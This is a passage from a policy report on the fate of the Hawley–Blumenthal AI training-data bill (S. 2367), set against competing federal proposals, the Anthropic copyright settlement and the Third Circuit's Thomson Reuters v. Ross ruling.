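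The conservative coalition was closer to Hawley. It cited a survey by the Human Artistry Campaign, which lobbies for artists, in which 87 per cent of Trump voters wanted developers to get permission before training commercial systems on creative works. But it also said it would be premature and reckless for Congress to put "its thumb on the scale" against rights holders while courts were still deciding cases, whereas the bill would intervene in their favour.

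### The argument about waiting, and about China

Lee advised waiting for the courts partly because of the race with China, which he said planned to lead the world in AI by 2030. He cited the view of David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, that the United States would lose the race without a path to fair use. Hawley asked whether an unelected "AI czar" should decide what rights Americans have. He told Lee that mass training on authors' work might enrich American corporations but would do so by impoverishing American citizens.

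Hawley told St. Louis Public Radio that the way to stop China from getting ahead was "to quit selling our chips to China", according to KCUR. Chip limits might slow Chinese developers, but they would not help American ones obtain consent faster. The publishers noted in their statement that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek had acknowledged using material from Anna's Archive. The bill could in principle apply to a Chinese company that did business in the United States, but an American author would struggle to collect money from the company.

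Smith's testimony about music gave supporters a better reply. He argued that Spotify and Netflix would probably not exist if courts had sided with the file-sharing services Napster and Grokster in the early 2000s. He said enforcement pushed the market towards licensed services that consumers liked. This answers the claim that copyright stifles innovation, but it is weaker evidence that Congress must act, because courts decided both cases under existing law.

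### The president and the technology industry

President Trump sided with Lee in a speech on 23 July 2025, two days after the sponsors introduced the bill. He said that an AI programme could not succeed if developers had to pay for "every single article, book or anything else that you've read", IAPP reported. His AI Action Plan, released the same day, did not address the copyright dispute. The bill would require permission, not payment, but Hawley expected permission to lead to payment, so he and Trump did disagree. IAPP predicted an "uphill climb" for the bill because it could expose AI developers to so much private litigation while Washington favoured deregulation.

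The industry's view of the bill is harder to establish. Biometric Update's *Senators move to block unauthorized use of PII in AI models* reported that some AI companies feared slower innovation and costly licensing, and that privacy advocates liked the broad definition of covered data. It named no companies or privacy groups, so it is weak evidence of what either side thought.

Searches found no statement on S. 2367 from three technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), NetChoice and Chamber of Progress. CCIA and NetChoice had joined TechNet in filing a brief in a copyright case over OpenAI's training. In October 2025, NetChoice (2025) also praised the White House's plan for a "consistent, light-touch national framework". S. 2367 would fit badly with such a framework because it would let states set stricter rules, but that does not establish that NetChoice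 opposed it. Hawley told St. Louis Public Radio he was sure that "all those tech guys" would be against the bill, but he did not name any company that had objected.

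## What happened to the bill, and what did Congress and the courts do instead?

S. 2367 was introduced and referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 21 July 2025, and it seems to have stayed there. The U.S. Senate record of the bill lists no other action as of 9 June 2026. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a hearing on the bill, a committee vote, a new cosponsor or a companion bill in the House. Hawley held his hearing on piracy before the bill was introduced.

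The 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and a bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses. To become law, S. 2367 would have to pass the committee, the full Senate (where most legislation needs 60 votes) and the House in about four weeks. It would then need the signature of a president who has spoken against making developers pay for the works used to train their models. Hawley and Blumenthal, whose terms both run until at least 2029, could introduce the same text in the next Congress, but it would get a new number and have to start over.

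Most other AI bills in this Congress have not become law either. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list last updated on 3 August, shows one that had, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. It makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them. The Senate had also passed a bill that would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue. Senators were therefore willing to create a private right of action over AI, although far more people defend AI training than deepfake pornography.

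### The sponsors' other AI bills

In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a different AI bill, S. 2938. It would set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, so it deals with what the systems might do, whereas S. 2367 deals with whose data goes into them. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators had written to congressional leaders about swarms of AI agents hacking into public websites. House Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that his chamber would do nothing on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election.

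Two of Hawley's other bills also use the word "liable" and are easy to confuse with S. 2367, but they address damage from finished AI systems rather than permission to train them. The AI LEAD Act, which he sponsored with Durbin, would let people sue over harm that an AI system causes, much as they can sue over a faulty car. His bill with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, would hold the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

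### Senator Blackburn's framework

The idea behind S. 2367 resurfaced in December 2025 in a much larger proposal. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a summary of what she called the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, intended as a single national rulebook for AI. According to her office's *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), it would create a federal right for individuals to sue companies that used their personal or copyrighted data to train AI without explicit consent. CFO Dive reported that successful plaintiffs could get statutory and punitive damages, injunctions and legal fees. This was close to S. 2367, but the summary described a right to sue over AI training, whereas the Hawley–Blumenthal bill covers almost any exploitation of the data.

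The right to sue over training data was apparently gone by March 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn released the text of her discussion draft on 18 March, and her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* covers all 17 titles without mentioning such a right. Roll Call's *AI draft bill would revamp online landscape* named many of the bills that Blackburn had folded into her draft. Hawley had sponsored or co-sponsored four of them, including the AI LEAD Act and the proposal for a federal evaluation programme, but the article did not list S. 2367. A version of it could still be in the draft's 291 pages, but both accounts would probably have mentioned a new federal right to sue over training data.

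The draft instead attacks the fair use defence directly. Title XV would amend the Copyright Act so that copying or processing copyrighted works to train AI without authorisation "does not constitute fair use", in the words of the official summary. S. 2367 would bypass that defence without changing it. The difference matters a good deal to particular plaintiffs:

- A film studio or newspaper company would gain from Blackburn's draft, because it could sue for infringement without having to fight over fair use. It could not sue under S. 2367 at all.
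- A novelist who never registered her book would gain less. The developer would lose its main defence, but the registration rules would still limit when she could sue and what she could recover.
- Someone whose face or browsing history was in a training set would get no claim from Title XV, because she owns no copyright in either. Another title would protect her voice and likeness against digital replicas, but only if somebody distributed one.
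- A biographer who quoted a novelist's letters would be safer under Blackburn's draft, because Title XV removes fair use only for AI. S. 2367 has no such limit.

Blackburn's draft would also make it harder for developers to hide copying through distillation, which means training a new model on the output of an existing one. A developer that does this may never handle the original books. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) explains that the draft would presume the new model contains the copyrighted training material. To rebut this presumption, the developer would need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, that it had used only authorised material or that the model could not reproduce anyone's copyrighted expression.

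### The White House framework

Two days after Blackburn released her draft, the White House published its own National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding list of requests to Congress. Latham & Watkins quotes the administration's view that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". But the administration acknowledged that others disagreed and wanted the courts to settle the fair use question. It asked Congress not to do anything that would influence how judges decide it.

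Blackburn's Title XV would plainly go against that request, and S. 2367 would go against its spirit by making developers liable regardless of what the judges decided. The framework also called for Congress to preempt burdensome state AI laws, while S. 2367 would preserve every state law in force when the bill is enacted.

The framework's one offer to rights holders was a suggestion that Congress consider letting them negotiate licences with AI companies collectively, without risking antitrust liability for price-fixing. This might have helped Meta, which had found nobody who could license books in bulk. But a developer that expects to win on fair use has little reason to buy a licence, so collective bargaining would strengthen rights holders' position only if the developer had a real chance of losing in court.

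Both sides welcomed parts of the framework. *Fair Use and Artificial Intelligence Policy Recommendations for Global AI Leadership* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, cited the framework as clarifying that training does not "inherently" violate copyright law. The administration's own claim was stronger. Keith Kupferschmid, chief executive of the Copyright Alliance, was pleased that the White House had acknowledged differing views about fair use (Copyright Alliance, 2026).

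### Critics and supporters of Blackburn's draft

The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, made the sharpest criticism in *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). It argued that Title XV would force developers to license every copyrighted work in their training data, and that this was incompatible with a thriving American AI industry. It also said Title XV departed from both the White House framework and "established law". Title XV does depart from the framework, but the claim about established law is an overstatement, because in April 2026 no federal appeals court had yet ruled on AI training, and the trial judges who had ruled disagreed with one another.

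The think tank had a stronger argument about AI output. To prove infringement today, an author has to show that the new work is substantially similar to hers. Blackburn's draft would make AI output infringing if it "reproduces or derives from" copyrighted works, but does not define "derives from". Since everything a language model writes derives in some sense from its training data, the think tank warned that this test could make almost every major model illegal. S. 2367 has a milder version of the same problem. It covers output "substantially derived from" a person's data, which is narrower, but it also covers output that merely "imitates" that data.

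Blackburn's office listed the draft's supporters in April, in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* (2026). The Authors Guild said the legislation would provide "clarity and legal certainty". The list also includes the Motion Picture Association, which had told the Senate in 2025 that judges should decide fair use case by case. In its statement, the association thanked Blackburn for protecting intellectual property and facilitating responsible innovation but did not mention Title XV, so the statement is doubtful evidence that the studios had changed their minds.

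The Authors Guild was still lobbying for S. 2367 on 20 and 21 May 2026, when it sent a delegation to Washington to ask for the bill and for Blackburn's framework. The delegation included David Baldacci, who had testified at Hawley's hearing, and Charles Graeber, one of the three authors who sued Anthropic. The Guild's *Authors Go to Washington* describes twelve meetings with members of Congress, eight Democrats and four Republicans, including Hawley and Blackburn. Several offices promised to follow up on legislative language, but the examples the Guild gave were other bills.

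### Bills that would force disclosure

The Guild also lobbied for two narrower bills that would let authors find out whether a developer had used their work. Authors can hardly sue over training they do not know about, and S. 2367 has no provision to help them find out before they sue.

The TRAIN Act, sponsored in the Senate by Peter Welch, would let copyright owners obtain an administrative subpoena, which is an order to hand over information that can be issued without a lawsuit. Owners could use it to see a developer's training records, according to Ripon Advance's *Blackburn's bipartisan bill targets illegal use of copyrighted material for AI training*. Blackburn included the bill in her draft as Title XIII. Her summary says that owners would have to swear that they believed in good faith that the developer had trained on their work, and that they wanted the records to protect their rights.

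The Foundation for American Innovation objected that such a test is "effectively self-certifying". The objection has some force, even though a false oath has consequences, because models have trained on millions of books and most published novelists could sincerely swear that theirs were probably among them. The foundation also pointed out that an existing copyright subpoena identifies only the alleged infringer, while this one would reveal proprietary records about training data.

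The CLEAR Act, from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, would require a developer that used copyrighted material to train a generative model to file a notice with the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, whether or not an author suspected the use. This would be manageable for a company that had bought a known set of books, but much harder for one that had scraped the web, where nearly every page has a copyright owner and few owners have registered. In August 2026, Steptoe's tracker listed both bills as introduced, with no further progress.

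Neither bill requires consent or changes the law of fair use. An author who learned from a subpoena that a developer had copied her novel would still have to sue under the Copyright Act and might lose.

| Proposal | How it would work | Who could use it | Personal data used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2367 | Lawsuit over use without consent | Individuals | Covered |
| Blackburn's summary, December 2025 | Lawsuit over training without consent | Individuals | Covered |
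| Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | No fair use defence for unauthorised training | Copyright owners, including companies | No right to sue in the official summary |
| TRAIN Act | Subpoena for training records | Copyright owners | Not covered |
| CLEAR Act | Notice to the Register of Copyrights | Anyone who reads the notices | Not covered |
| White House framework | Courts decide fair use; Congress considers collective licensing | Rights holders | Existing protections for children only |

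House members proposed pieces of S. 2367 separately, according to Steptoe's tracker. The People-First Chatbot Act would bar chatbot providers from training on adults' chat logs without affirmative consent, ban training on children's chat logs entirely, and let people sue. Of the bills on the tracker, it is the closest to the privacy half of S. 2367, but it covers only what users tell a chatbot, not what a developer scrapes from elsewhere. The CREATOR Act would give visual artists control over commercial imitations of their style, but would exempt certain uses that S. 2367 would not. Neither House bill had moved beyond introduction by August.

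### The Anthropic settlement

While these bills were pending, the authors who sued Anthropic reached a $1.5 billion settlement without any new law. The Authors Guild calls it the largest copyright settlement in history. It was approved in July 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. The settlement covered about 480,000 books, or roughly $3,000 per book before legal fees and any publisher's share.

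Anthropic was willing to pay so much because of the statutory damages it faced under copyright law. For 480,000 books, those damages would have ranged from $360 million, at the ordinary minimum of $750 a work, to $72 billion, at the maximum of $150,000 a work for wilful infringement. Alsup had certified a class action, so a single trial could have decided the whole sum.

Only the pirated library was still at issue after Alsup's ruling, so the settlement's $3,000 is a price for downloading a book from a shadow library. Mills's description of the settlement as a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material is misleading, because the figure gives little indication of what a developer would owe for training on a web page that anyone can read, or on a second-hand book that it bought and scanned.

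An author with several registered books got more from the settlement than she would have from the minimum damages in S. 2367. Ten eligible books would bring in about $30,000 before deductions, whereas the bill's $1,000 minimum appears to apply once per person. But Alsup had limited the class to books whose owners had registered them within certain deadlines. That limit and the number of duplicates help explain why more than seven million pirated copies yielded only 480,000 eligible works. A self-published novelist who had never registered her books got nothing, and S. 2367 would help authors like her most.

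### The first ruling from an appeals court

On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled against the AI developer in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes the decision as the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

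Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in a court's opinion. Ross, a startup, used material derived from those headnotes to train a rival search tool. Lawyers could type in a question and get back relevant passages from court opinions, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) describes. The court held that 2,243 headnotes were original enough for copyright protection and that Ross had not made fair use of them. Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, argued that the judges cared less about the model than about its purpose, which was to compete with Westlaw. Ross had shut its platform in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, so the outcome will affect it little.

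Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance was optimistic for rights holders in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Mills went further and reported that training is not fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging. If that were the rule, it would be consistent with the Copyright Office's position on lost licence fees and contrary to those of both Alsup and Chhabria, and most developers would be in legal trouble.

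That reading is probably too broad. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court "went out of its way" to say that this was not a generative AI case. Still, copyright lawyers expected plaintiffs to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately. Ross copied a competitor's product to build a substitute for it. A chatbot trained on millions of novels does not replace any one of them so directly, though judges who accept Chhabria's theory of market dilution could still find that it harms the market for them. The ruling also does not bind the federal courts in California, where authors sued Anthropic and Meta.

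In early November, Williams (2026) still described the question as unsettled in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*. Some plaintiffs had started to look for claims other than infringement. Mills reported that Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic in October partly for bypassing technological protections, which American law treats as a separate wrong.
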